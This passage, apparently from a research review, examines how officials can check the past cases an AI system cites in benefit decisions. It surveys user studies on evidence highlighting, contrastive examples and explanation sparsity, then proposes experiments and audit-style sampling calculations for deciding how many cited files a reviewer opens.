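Irons and colleagues chose three passages as a rule of thumb, to allow for some imperfect retrieval without overloading people. No group saw one passage or five, so the experiment does not show that three is the best number. They also discarded the results for any article where a participant had mostly not opened the material, and replaced participants who did this repeatedly. The figures therefore describe people who look at the evidence, which most chatbot users do not.

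False answers written for a study may also be easier to catch than an AI's real mistakes. No paragraph in the article could support the false answer about drones, whereas an AI that misreads a past claim will often cite a passage that seems to support its answer. But the participants were members of the public with no stake in the result, and a trained officer might read more carefully.

### Evidence that a tool selects

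Some tools try to save reading time by picking out the evidence that matters. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) presents one for web agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by browsing websites. An agent looking for the cheapest student flat in Detroit, for example, may visit several pages and abandon some of its searches. HANSEL uses a language model to choose the pages the answer depends on, then reopens them with the agent's search settings in place and highlights the relevant parts. On 96 tasks, it cut the average number of pages from 5.18 to 2.36. Human annotators considered about 80% of the chosen pages relevant, and HANSEL found 86% of the relevant pages.

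Fourteen people then each checked eight answers, half of which were wrong. They used HANSEL for four answers and ordinary links to the visited pages for the other four. When the agent was wrong, they had to find the right answer themselves. For the answers they got right, they took an average of 130.4 seconds with HANSEL, compared with 167.7 seconds with links.

The gains in accuracy were much less certain. When the agent was right, participants submitted the correct answer 96.4% of the time with HANSEL and 89.3% with links. When it was wrong, they submitted the correct answer 67.9% of the time with HANSEL and 60.7% with links. Each percentage is based on 28 answers, so each gain amounts to two answers, and the overall difference was not statistically significant.

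Participants' confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. They became more confident with fewer pages, whereas the handicappers in Slovic's study became more confident with more facts, so a short list doesn't necessarily prevent overconfidence. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected steps, not that the steps were correct. In one task, the agent had searched for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit, and a participant could miss the error by checking only that it had entered a location and sorted by price.

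*PAGEGUIDE* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension that highlights the evidence for an AI's answer on the web page itself. Each of 92 students judged eight answers, four with highlights and four without, and about half of the answers were wrong.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers judged correctly | 71% | 86% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 60% | 70% |
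| Time on right answers | 82 seconds | 71 seconds |
| Time on wrong answers | 76 seconds | 77 seconds |

Highlights raised overall accuracy from 65% to 77%, a statistically significant gain. Unlike the three passages in the CSIRO experiment, they made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they helped with both text and visual evidence. But on long, crowded pages such as timetables and maps, students were right only 53% of the time without highlights and 62% with them, compared with about 50% for guessing.

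The paper gives overall average times of 73 seconds without highlights and 67 with them. The times in its table average 79 and 74 seconds instead, but the saving is 5 or 6 seconds either way. All of the saving came from correct answers. A highlight can quickly confirm a correct answer, but when it doesn't support the answer, a careful reader still has to look for support elsewhere on the page. An office that estimates checking time from correct recommendations may allow too little time for wrong ones.

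Students could read the same pages with or without highlights, but they scrolled less and selected less text with them, which suggests that much of the benefit came from knowing where to look. Most of the academic reviewers surveyed by Fang and colleagues had said that finding the exact passage was an obstacle. Marking the decisive paragraph in each of ten files might help an officer more than removing seven of the files, but no experiment has compared the two.

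### Examples from rival classes

A system can also change which examples people see without changing how many. In *PCNN*, a paper on a bird-identification method, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) recruited 60 non-specialists from their own institution and showed them photographs of birds, each with the AI's guess at the species and five example photographs. For 33 participants, all five examples came from the species the AI had named. The other 27 saw one example from each of the five species the AI ranked most likely. Each person accepted or rejected the AI's answer for 30 birds, drawn from a pool with equal numbers of right and wrong AI answers.

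| | Five from the named species | One from each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| All answers judged correctly | 54.55% | 64.58% |
| Right answers accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |

People rejected more than twice as many wrong answers when the same number of examples included similar species. Someone who compares a bird with five Caspian terns that look like it has little reason to doubt that it is a Caspian tern. Photographs of other terns show how small the differences between species are. People also rejected more right answers, so some of the change was general suspicion, but they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers grew from 13 points to 29.

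The ten cases cited in the hospital example are all refusals, just as the five photographs all show the named species. Adding the most similar claims that were granted would let the overseer compare the two outcomes.

The benefit of showing examples from five species depends on how often the AI is wrong. Half of the AI's answers in the experiment were wrong, but it was right on about 88.6% of the full set of test photographs. If people accepted and rejected answers at the same rates on the full set, they would judge 76% of answers correctly with examples from five species and 83% with examples from one. Someone who accepted every answer would be correct 88.6% of the time. Examples from five species would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 29% of the time.

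Overall accuracy gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. In this calculation, mixed examples are worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer is more than about three times as harmful as rejecting a right one. An office could reasonably decide that it is if rejecting a recommendation only sends the claim for a second look, while accepting a wrong one denies somebody money. But the evidence on rare errors suggests that people would catch a smaller share of wrong answers when there are fewer of them, which would weaken the case for mixed examples.

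Nguyen, Chen and colleagues limited the display to five examples to keep it readable, and did not test other numbers on people. They did vary the number of examples used by a program that compares photographs to correct the AI's guesses. Although the program does not tire, using up to three examples of each likely species instead of one raised accuracy only from 88.59% to 88.83%.

Similar examples can also mislead. In *Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022), 149 people predicted whether an image classifier would label each of 60 photographs as being about baseball. They learned the classifier's actual answer after each prediction. The photographs came in three rounds of 20, and in the last two rounds one group also saw the four photographs most similar to the one being judged, according to features from the classifier.

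In the final round, people shown neighbours predicted 14.3 of the classifier's 20 labels correctly, compared with 12.8 for people not shown them. The difference was statistically significant, but the classifier labelled about 14 photographs correctly in each round, so somebody who always expected it to be right would have scored about 14 without looking at any neighbours.

The neighbours helped when most of them belonged to the class that the classifier chose, and tended to hurt when few did. Glasgow and colleagues deliberately picked photographs whose neighbours often belonged to the other class. They also reduced 4,096 features to two before measuring distance, so some of the neighbours may not have been close in the original feature space.

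The neighbours also affected people's own judgement of the photographs. This group's accuracy at recognising whether a photograph was about baseball fell from 98.9% before the neighbours appeared to about 93% afterwards, while the other group's stayed at about 98%. On one photograph, 56% of people with neighbours were right, compared with 99% of people without them. If this happens with something as familiar as baseball, an officer could also misread a new claim after reading several similar older ones.

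The two experiments are compatible because their photographs and tasks differed. The bird photographs represented specific alternatives that the AI had considered, and people had to decide whether its answer was right. The baseball photographs were just the nearest ones, and people had to predict the AI's answer, including its mistakes. A reviewer probably gains more from a granted claim when the display identifies it as the closest case with the opposite outcome.

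### Number, content and form

The experiments separate into those that changed the number of items and those that changed something else.

| Study | What differed between conditions | Did only the number change? |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and colleagues; Lage and colleagues | Length of a set of rules, from 2 to 10 lines | Yes, for rules |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | 8, 16 or 32 concepts | Yes, for concepts |
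| *More Isn't Always Better* | One, three or five AI advisers | Yes, for advisers |
| Irons and colleagues | Three passages, a whole article or an AI explanation | No, the form changed too |
| Zhang and colleagues | Selected pages or links to all pages | No, the layout and highlighting changed too |
| Nguyen, Bui and colleagues | Highlights or no highlights | No, the pages were the same |
| Nguyen, Chen and colleagues | Which five examples people saw | No, the number was fixed |
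| Glasgow and colleagues | No neighbours or four | Only none against four |

How often people rejected wrong answers differed most when the content or form of what they saw changed. Showing people a different set of five birds raised the share of wrong answers they rejected by 27 percentage points. Showing people an AI explanation instead of three passages lowered that share by about 40 points. The studies that varied only the number of items did not measure this share, so changing the number could have just as large an effect.

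The form of the information also mattered in Chen and colleagues' study, where the AI alone was right in about 62.5% of cases. On both tasks, people who saw similar past cases with the AI's predictions did better than the AI and people without AI help. People who saw feature scores did not, and when the AI was wrong, they were less accurate than people without AI help.

In many of these studies, the researchers chose the number of examples without testing its effect. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) always showed three nearest neighbours with each handwritten symbol. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people could open two pieces of evidence before deciding whether to rely on an AI fact-checker. These choices, like the three passages and the five birds, can make a small number look well established, although none of the studies compared it with a larger one.

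A direct test could use the same past cases for everyone and show different groups the top one, three or ten. Each group would need the same layout and time limit, and the researchers would have to report results for right and wrong decisions separately. This would still not fully isolate the effect of number, because each extra case adds new facts as well as more reading. Another group could therefore see three cases plus near-copies of them. If this group did as badly as people with ten different cases, the cause would probably be the extra reading. If it did better, the cause would be the variety of facts to compare.

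## Which measure of breadth predicts success in checking

No known experiment has tested which measure of breadth best predicts how well people check an AI's cited examples. A direct test would measure the breadth of each list of examples in several ways, have people accept or reject the AI's decisions, and see which measure best predicted their success. The closest studies show people features instead of examples, or record their ratings instead of whether they decide correctly, and most do both. The case for any one measure therefore rests on indirect evidence and calculation.

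### Fraud analysts and Shapley explanations

The closest study is *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, by researchers at the fraud-detection company Feedzai and the University of Porto. Its 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases such as card payments and loan applications. For each case, they saw a model's risk score, usually with an explanation, and chose "risk" or "no risk". They also rated their confidence and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

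The explanations were Shapley values, which credit each feature with its average effect on the model's output across combinations of the other features. The calculation must replace the features left out of a combination with something, and the study compared eight ways of doing this. It measured concentration by dividing the L1 norm of the scores by the L2 norm, which gives the square root of the inverse Simpson number.

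In the table below, a low rank means a type of explanation usually had more concentrated scores than the others. The remaining columns are odds ratios. The accuracy and confidence ratios compare each type with no explanation, and the clarity ratios compare each type with the average explanation.

| What replaces a missing feature | Average rank for concentration | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
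|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values from cases with outputs in a chosen range | 2.2 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |
| Zero | 4.0 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| The average value | 4.4 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Values from other cases, drawn together | 4.4 | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Values from other cases, drawn separately | 5.0 | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Values that would change the prediction | 5.2 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
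| Random values within a range | 5.3 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Values from similar cases | 5.7 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |

No type reliably improved accuracy. Across the eight types, the rank correlation between concentration and accuracy is exactly zero. But eight points are very few, and the accuracy estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the highest estimate runs from roughly 0.8 to 1.7, so the study could have missed a useful gain. Several types raised confidence, which the researchers see as a serious risk of automation bias.

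The researchers also used properties of the explanations to predict clarity and confidence in individual reviews, but not accuracy. They report that sparsity was negatively associated with confidence, and conclude that this contradicts the idea that simpler explanations are easier to understand. That conclusion requires a higher sparsity value to mean a more concentrated explanation, but in the ratio they define, a lower value means more concentration. If they used the ratio as defined, people were more confident when the scores were concentrated. They do not say whether they reversed it. The table doesn't show which version they used either, since the rank correlation between spread and confidence across the eight types is only about 0.16.

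Participants also saw only the four features with the largest scores, while the ratio covered all the features, which numbered between 6 and 54. Because the screen always showed four, the study didn't test the effect of a longer list.

### Breadth and people's ratings

Other researchers have compared breadth with people's opinions of explanations. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin et al., 2024) introduces PASTA, a benchmark for which 24 people in India rated explanations of image classifiers. Many of these explanations were heat maps that highlight parts of a picture. Five people answered six questions about each explanation, which produced 633,000 ratings.

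The researchers then calculated the Gini index of the heat maps. More concentrated maps got slightly lower ratings for trustworthiness (a correlation of −0.13) and ease of understanding (−0.08). These correlations were statistically significant because there were so many ratings, but breadth accounted for less than 2% of the variation. Trust correlated more strongly (about −0.25) with how much a map changed when the researchers added noise to the picture. Viewers take in a heat map at a glance, so these results are weak evidence about files that an officer opens one at a time.

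Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, studied explanations of how a case would have to differ for the model to change its answer. For instance, an explanation might list the features of a poisonous mushroom that would have to change for the model to class it as edible. In the study, 167 participants rated 85 explanations on qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail. The sparsity metric, which was the number of changed features, had a correlation below 0.1 in absolute value with the combined rating.

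That average combines subjects with different results. For mushrooms, several metrics, including sparsity, correlated with some of the ratings at −0.38 to −0.64. For obesity, the correlations were mostly positive, and for heart disease they were weak. Liedeker and colleagues infer that people preferred fewer changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. But participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the paper does not mention reversing the scale. If the analysis used the original numbers, both preferences were the opposite of those reported.

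Combining metrics did not solve the problem. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of seven metrics. In their detailed example, predictions of satisfaction with the heart disease explanations got worse once a model included more than three or four metrics. With only 25 or 30 explanations per subject, though, the study could reliably detect only large correlations, of about 0.5 or more.

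*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) is more informative because it measured performance. The researchers varied the properties of explanations and had people predict a model's output. Sparsity mattered more when people were under time pressure, so breadth could matter more for an officer with ten minutes per claim than for a participant in an unhurried experiment. But predicting a model's output is a different task from judging whether that output is right.

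### Disagreement between the measures

Only an experiment with people could show whether more concentrated explanations improve their decisions, but researchers sometimes assume that they do. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025), for example, describes low-entropy explanations as well suited to human decision-making. On one set of instructions, its method had an average entropy of about 1.4, compared with 2.4 for a rival method. If these figures use natural logarithms, they correspond to about 4 and 11 effective items.

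A different measure might also rank the same methods differently. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 ways of explaining models that read documents such as receipts and forms. It ranked the methods by entropy, the Gini index and a count of scores above a threshold. The correlations between these rankings were only 0.54 to 0.66. Effective complexity, which depends on how the model's prediction changes, had almost no correlation with any of them.

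This disagreement limits what each study can show. For example, the weak results for the Gini index in PASTA are not evidence against the coverage number. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cuts every method's list for an input to the same length before comparing entropies. This is fair to the methods, but it removes any effect of length and so rules out a test of the plain count.

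### The case for each measure

The best measure of breadth depends on how the officer chooses which files to open. This assumes that one of the earlier claims contains a mistake, that the chance of it being in a particular claim equals that claim's weight, and that the officer always recognises the mistake on opening the right file.

| How the officer chooses | Chance of finding the mistake | List A | List B | Measure that predicts it |
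|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four files at random, ignoring the weights | 4 divided by the number of files | 100% | 8% | Plain count |
| One file, with a probability equal to its weight | Sum of the squared weights | 25% | 25.5% | Inverse Simpson number |
| The four heaviest files | Their combined weight | 100% | 53% | Coverage of the top four |

The plain count is the easiest measure to explain, and it might predict success in checking because a long list could make people careless even about its most important items. In the experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues, people overlooked a larger share of the visible concepts when they had more concepts to look for. It would be evidence against the count if adding twenty claims with trivial weights to a list made no difference to how many mistakes people caught.

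The inverse Simpson number fits only the weighted lottery, which officers are unlikely to use. The number is almost the same for lists A and B, so a clear difference in success between the lists would be strong evidence against it.

Entropy, in bits, is a lower limit on the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to locate the mistake, if each question can cover any group of files. On average, list A takes two questions and list B at least 3.8. An officer could answer such questions with a searchable table but not with a stack of files, so entropy does not match any simple way of opening them. If people did much better on one of two lists with the same entropy, that would be evidence against entropy as a predictor of success in checking.

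Coverage has the strongest argument behind it because a busy officer would sensibly check the heaviest claims first, and the coverage number measures the workload this creates. The argument would be weaker if people did equally well on lists with very different coverage numbers, or if they ignored the order of the list. Academic reviewers, for example, chose which citations to check mainly by their importance to the argument.

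Coverage has an advantage partly because we assume that mistakes occur in proportion to weight. If every file were equally likely to contain the mistake, opening any four files would give the same chance of finding it, and the plain count would be the right measure. Which assumption is closer to the truth is an empirical question about the office's records and the AI system.

### An experiment to compare them

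Lists A and B cannot settle the matter on their own. If people caught fewer mistakes in list B, the inverse Simpson number would look wrong, but the other three measures would all have predicted the result. Two more invented lists can separate those three:

- List D has four claims with a weight of 0.24 each and twenty with a weight of 0.002 each.
- List E has one claim with a weight of 0.68, and 23 others share the remaining 0.32 equally.

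| | List A | List B | List D | List E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 4 | 51 | 24 | 24 |
| Entropy number | 4 | 14.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Inverse Simpson number | 4 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Coverage number for 90% | 4 | 41 | 4 | 17 |
| Weight of the top four | 100% | 53% | 96% | 72% |
| Mistakes caught, on the assumptions below | 80% | 42% | 77% | 58% |

If people check only the four heaviest claims and notice 80% of the mistakes in them, as the last row assumes, they would do considerably better on list D than on list E. The coverage number predicts this result. The inverse Simpson number predicts the opposite, and the count and the entropy number predict almost no difference. Comparing lists A and D tests the count, which rises from 4 to 24 while the coverage number stays the same.

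Lists D and E can use the same 24 files in the same order. Only the displayed weights and the likely position of the mistake would change, so neither the content of the files nor the amount of reading could explain a difference in success between the lists. Every participant would have the same time limit, long enough for about four careful checks.

The researchers would plant a mistake in one claim, such as a refusal for excess savings when the file shows savings below the limit. They would choose the claim at random, with a probability equal to its weight, and leave other lists free of mistakes. A participant would get credit only for naming the faulty claim, because otherwise someone who rejects everything would appear to catch every mistake. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) used a similar score for errors in an AI's reasoning.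 People located the faulty step 85.2% of the time with an interactive graph and 66.1% of the time with ordinary written reasoning.

Finding a faulty claim is not quite the same as successful verification, because a recommendation may still be right even if a claim with a weight of 0.002 is wrong. Participants should therefore also accept or reject each recommendation, and the researchers need to know the correct answers in advance.

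*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) reports an experiment in which some participants saw explanations with randomly chosen features and weights, which should have left them guessing. They were right 49.5% of the time on dense data but 60.2% on sparse data. The material can evidently affect scores even when the explanation contains no information, so a control group should see the same files without any weights.

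Every list should also have the same mix of refusals and grants. In the bird experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, people accepted more of the AI's answers when every example came from the species the AI had named.

### How many people it would take

For a comparison between two lists, the approximate number of judgements needed for each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

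p₁ and p₂ are the shares of mistakes that people catch. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Distinguishing a catch rate of 80% from one of 65% takes about 135 independent judgements per list, and distinguishing list D's expected 77% from list E's 58% takes about 90.

These numbers include only cases with a planted mistake. If half the cases have one, each list requires 270 judgements instead of 135, and if one case in ten does, it requires 1,350. The second design is more realistic, since people overlook more errors when errors are rare, but it requires five times as many judgements as the first.

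One person's judgements are not independent either, because a careful person tends to be careful every time. Suppose each participant judges eight cases that contain a mistake, and the correlation between one person's results is 0.1. The required number of judgements rises by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.1, from 135 to about 230, or 29 people per list. With a correlation of 0.3, it takes about 53 people per list. The higher correlation may be more realistic, since more than half of the participants shown citations in one chatbot experiment checked none of them.

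*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a good model for the rest of the method. The researchers showed 200 people line graphs that a simulated AI had supposedly sorted into two classes, with a highlight on the part it had used. Participants practised on 20 graphs, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more. The researchers controlled how much of the highlight covered the right part of the graph and kept its appearance otherwise the same.

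| Highlight on the right part | AI's answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. Before collecting data, Baer and colleagues decided that a drop of 10 percentage points would matter. They ran two tests on each comparison, one to detect any drop and one to rule out a drop of at least that size. They ruled out a drop that large between 70% and 55%. Between 100% and 85%, they could neither confirm a drop nor rule out one that large.

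The experiment on cited examples would need both tests because some measures predict equal results for two lists. Finding no difference between lists A and B would not be enough to support the inverse Simpson number. If people catch 80% of the mistakes in both lists, ruling out a 10-point drop takes about 198 independent judgements per list, more than detecting a 15-point difference does.

The inconclusive result also shows the value of a pilot. Baer and colleagues planned for about 50 people per group, assuming that individual scores would have a standard deviation of 17.3 points. In the group with fully correct highlights, it was 23.7, because some people scored very well and others were close to guessing. Given the variation in the top two groups, they would have needed about 74 people in each to reach the planned sensitivity.

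Participants' ratings of their own understanding could not replace the score for caught mistakes. In the group with 70% correct highlights, 40% of participants said they understood how the AI worked, as did 37% in the group with 55%, although their predictions were barely better than guessing. Good predictions did not prove understanding either. Only 12 of the 23 people who had fully correct highlights and predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers described the AI's rule correctly. For the same reason, participants who reject a benefit recommendation should have to say what is wrong with it.

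If researchers planted mistakes in proportion to weight, few would fall in the lightest claims. In list D, only about 5 of 135 would fall among the twenty lightest. Researchers could plant extra mistakes there and count each one for less in the analysis. They could then estimate how often people catch a mistake at each position on the list and recalculate the results for an office where mistakes are equally likely in every file.

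## Working out how many examples fit a review

No experiment has shown which measure of breadth predicts successful checking, but an office that uses an AI system still has to decide how many examples its officers should open. Two calculations can help. In the first, an officer divides the available time among the heaviest examples, and in the second, the officer draws examples at random. Both use invented inputs for illustration, so an office would have to measure its own before relying on the results.

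### Dividing the time among the heaviest examples

Suppose one cited example contains a fault, such as a false income figure. An officer has T seconds and divides them equally among the k heaviest examples. If the faulty file is one of them, the chance of finding the fault is:

1 − exp(−T / (kτ))

τ (tau) is the number of seconds an officer must spend on a faulty file to have a 63% chance of finding the fault. Spending twice as long raises the chance to 86%, and three times as long raises it to 95%. If the chance that the fault is in a particular example equals that example's weight, the chance that it is in one of the k files equals their coverage. The officer's overall chance of finding the fault is therefore the coverage multiplied by the formula above.

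With a budget of 120 seconds and a τ of 20 seconds, the three invented lists give these results:

| Files opened | Seconds per file | Fault found if the file has it | List A | List B | List C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 99.8% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 60 | 95% | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 40 | 86% | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 30 | 78% | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 24 | 70% | only 4 files | 0.38 | 0.70 |

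The best number of files for the officer to open is three for list C and one for list B, although this leaves half of list B's weight unread. Each further file from list B would add only 1% to the coverage and take time from the file that matters most.

Some lists are so broad that a reviewer will probably miss the fault however many examples they open. With twenty equally weighted examples, opening all of them gives a 26% chance of finding the fault, and opening fewer gives a lower chance. The chance is always below T/τ times the largest weight, a limit of 6 × 0.05, or 30%, in this case.

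The officer has ten minutes for the hospital claim. If τ is 100 seconds, opening either three or four files gives a chance of about 61%. If τ is 60 seconds, five files are best (73%), and if it is 200 seconds, two are best (47%). An office that guesses τ badly could tell its officers to open more than twice as many files as they should.

Equal shares are simple, but giving more time to likelier places works slightly better. The best plan divides the time so that an extra second would help equally in each place searched. For list C, that means about 49, 35, 21, 7 and 7 seconds, which raises the chance of finding the fault from 76% to 78%. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) recounts how the mathematics of dividing a search came from the US Navy's hunt for submarines in the Second World War.

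For list B, the same rule allots 79 seconds to the first file and less than one second to each of the other fifty, which is absurd. Under the formula, even a glance is useful, but an officer has to open a file and find the right page before checking anything. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, considered this kind of formula fairly realistic for many military searches but unsuitable for some others. If opening each file takes 10 seconds, the best number for list C falls from three to two, though the two results are almost the same (69% and 68%).

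The best plan also depends on knowing where faults are likely to be. Hong gives examples in which a plan that is optimal on paper always has a lower true chance of success than some other plan. List C shows how this can happen. If a fault is equally likely to be in any of the five files, whatever their weights, a reviewer who follows the plan that is optimal on paper finds it 60% of the time, and one who spends equal time on all five files finds it 70% of the time.

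### Drawing examples at random

Auditors face a similar problem when an account has too many transactions to check. The *Financial Audit Manual* from GAO (2026), the US government's audit office, describes one solution, called monetary-unit sampling. Every dollar has the same chance of selection, so an auditor is ten times as likely to pick a $10,000 invoice as a $1,000 one. An officer can use the examples' weights in the same way, drawing each example with a probability equal to its share of the decision.

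If faulty examples hold a fifth of the weight, the probability that n draws all miss them is 0.8ⁿ. This falls below 5% at 14 draws, however many examples the system cites. If the officer recognises a fault only 60% of the time, each draw succeeds with a probability of 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12, and the number of draws needed rises to 24. Four draws give a 59% chance of catching a fault with perfect recognition and a 40% chance at the lower rate.

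Auditors use similar arithmetic. A standard auditing table is based on the Poisson distribution, according to *Test Martingales for bounded random variables* (2021). That approximation gives 15 draws here instead of 14. Government auditors set a stricter target when they test whether transactions comply with the law. They generally want to detect a violation rate of 5%. When the organisation's own controls are weak, this takes a sample of at least 58 for 95% confidence, and few officers could open that many files for one decision.

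The figure of 24 draws assumes that the officer has a fresh 60% chance of spotting a fault each time a faulty file comes up, even if the officer has already read that file. The same file can come up several times because the officer puts each example back after drawing it. If one file holds the whole faulty fifth and the officer misses its fault on the first reading, the officer may well miss it again. In that case, the chance of finding the fault can't exceed 60%, however many draws the officer makes. The figure is more reliable when the faults are spread over many files.

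The officer's chance of recognising a fault also depends on the time spent on each check. Checking 14 examples in 120 seconds leaves less than 9 seconds for each. With a τ of 20 seconds, the officer would recognise only 35% of the faults, and the chance of finding at least one would be 64% instead of 95%. Recognising 60% of the faults takes about 18 seconds per check, so 24 checks would take more than seven minutes.

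### Which method needs fewer files

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways to estimate what fraction of a company's recorded money is misstated. If the auditor wants complete certainty, the best method is to check the largest transactions first and stop when the rest are too small to matter. If a small risk of error is acceptable, the auditor can stop much earlier by drawing transactions at random.

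How much earlier depends on how the weight is spread across the list. The next table covers the case where faulty examples make up a fifth of the weight and the officer recognises every fault. The figure in the second row is below 14 because some draws repeat a file.

| | Hospital claim | List B | List C | Twenty equal examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files needed to be certain, heaviest first | 5 | 32 | 3 | 17 |
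| Different files in 14 random draws, on average | 5.8 | 7.6 | 4.0 | 10.2 |

For the hospital claim and list C, random draws have no advantage, because the officer opens slightly more files on average and still has a small chance of missing the fault. For list B, random draws let the officer open about eight files instead of 32. An office could therefore open the heaviest files when the list is short or steep, and draw at random when it has a long tail.

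A review can also combine the two methods. GAO allows auditors to check all the largest items, such as every inventory item worth over $10 million, and sample the rest. In list B, the heaviest claim carries half the weight. If an officer checks it and finds it sound, any faulty claims that make up a fifth of the total weight must be in the other half, where they make up 40% of the weight. Six random draws from that half have a 95% chance of finding a fault, so seven checks in total are enough.

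Random draws also let an office judge how good the AI's citations are in general. GAO says it is incorrect to project results from hand-picked items to untested ones. An officer who finds no fault in the three heaviest claims cannot conclude anything about the other seven from that, but if a random sample has no faults, the officer can put an upper limit on the share of the whole list that is likely to be faulty. The office could pool a few random draws from each of several hundred decisions to estimate the faulty share across all of them, without anyone having to make 14 checks on one claim.

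Who makes the draw also matters. Shekhar and colleagues imagine someone who knows which transactions are misstated and wants to convince an observer of the total by revealing only a few. Any fixed selection would leave the observer suspicious of the rest. A supplier that chooses which examples an officer sees is in much the same position, so the office should make the random draw itself.

An office that has a program for spotting suspicious files can use it to help choose which files to check. Shekhar and colleagues multiply each transaction's value by an AI system's estimate of how badly it is misstated, then sample transactions with probability proportional to the result. In their simulations, accurate estimates reduced the number of checks needed. When they didn't know how accurate the estimates were, they sampled in proportion to value alone and used the estimates only to refine the result,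 which limited the harm from bad estimates.

### Faults that the calculations can miss

The first calculation assumes a single fault. If list C contains two independent faults, three files are still best, and the officer finds at least one fault 94% of the time but both only 57% of the time. The second calculation allows for any number of faults but assumes that one is enough to raise the alarm. An office that accepts one faulty draw needs 22 draws instead of 14 to be 95% sure of noticing when a fifth of the weight is faulty.

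If all ten refusals share a mistake, any one of the files will contain it, but other faults appear only when the officer compares files. For example, two earlier claims might have the same facts but opposite outcomes, and each might look reasonable alone. If each has a weight of 0.1, four random draws include both only 10% of the time, and 14 draws include both 59% of the time. The officer would still have to notice the contradiction. If the officer opens the heaviest files instead, the review includes both claims only if both rank high enough.

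Duplicate claims waste time under both methods, which is another reason to merge them first. GAO tells auditors to look for duplicate items before testing a population.

Neither method can find a relevant case that the system never cited. Auditors look for missing records by starting from an independent source. To find unrecorded sales, GAO suggests picking shipments from a shipping log and checking whether each one appears in the accounts. An officer could search the office's records for similar claims it granted and check whether the system cited them. *GANDR* (2026), which describes a system for auditing legal answers, reports the same gap in its validation. Two legally trained people judged the claims a tool had extracted from the answers, but their review could not reveal claims the tool had dropped.

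Both methods also assume that the last check is as good as the first. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for aviation security research, describes a study in which airport screeners with a high workload began to miss more planted items after ten minutes. If tiredness raised τ from 20 to 30 seconds, the best number for list C would drop from three to two.

### Measuring checking time and recognition

An office can estimate both inputs by planting faults in copies of old files and asking officers to find them. *CiteAudit* (2026), a test for software that verifies references, shows one way to make the faults. Its researchers altered real citations to create false ones, then checked every label by hand.

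If officers spend t seconds on each file and find a share r of the planted faults, then:

τ = −t / ln(1 − r)

Officers who find 60% of the faults in 30 seconds have a τ of about 33 seconds. This estimate is imprecise unless the trial is large. With 50 planted faults, the true recognition rate could plausibly be from 46% to 74%, which puts τ between 23 and 48 seconds and the number of random draws between 19 and 31. With 200 faults, the plausible range for τ narrows to between 27 and 40 seconds. Both ranges assume independent results, and they would be wider if the same few officers judged all the files.

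The trial should use at least two time limits, because a single one can't show whether the formula fits. With a τ of 33 seconds, officers should find 84% of the faults in 60 seconds. If they find only 65%, they probably can't recognise some faults however long they look, such as an income figure that only a payroll record could disprove. The office would then have to multiply every result by the highest detection rate officers can reach. If that rate is 80%, the best number of examples for list C is still three, but the chance of finding the fault falls from 76% to 61%.

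Software can record review times. *TQTS-Bench* (2026), a set of human-verified database questions and answers, used a review tool that logged each person's active review time. An office needs to measure active time because a file can stay open while an officer answers the telephone.

The office also has to decide how many faults to plant. *GANDR* gave its two annotators 37 claims from each of four categories, some of them rare, without telling them that the numbers were equal. With this method, the office can estimate how well people recognise rare faults without using thousands of files. But a trial with many faults will probably make officers look better than they are at work, because people miss more errors when errors are rare.

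Airports avoid part of this problem by planting faults in real work. Their X-ray systems sometimes add the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and record whether the screener notices it. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) covers 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The images appeared in 2.9% of bags.

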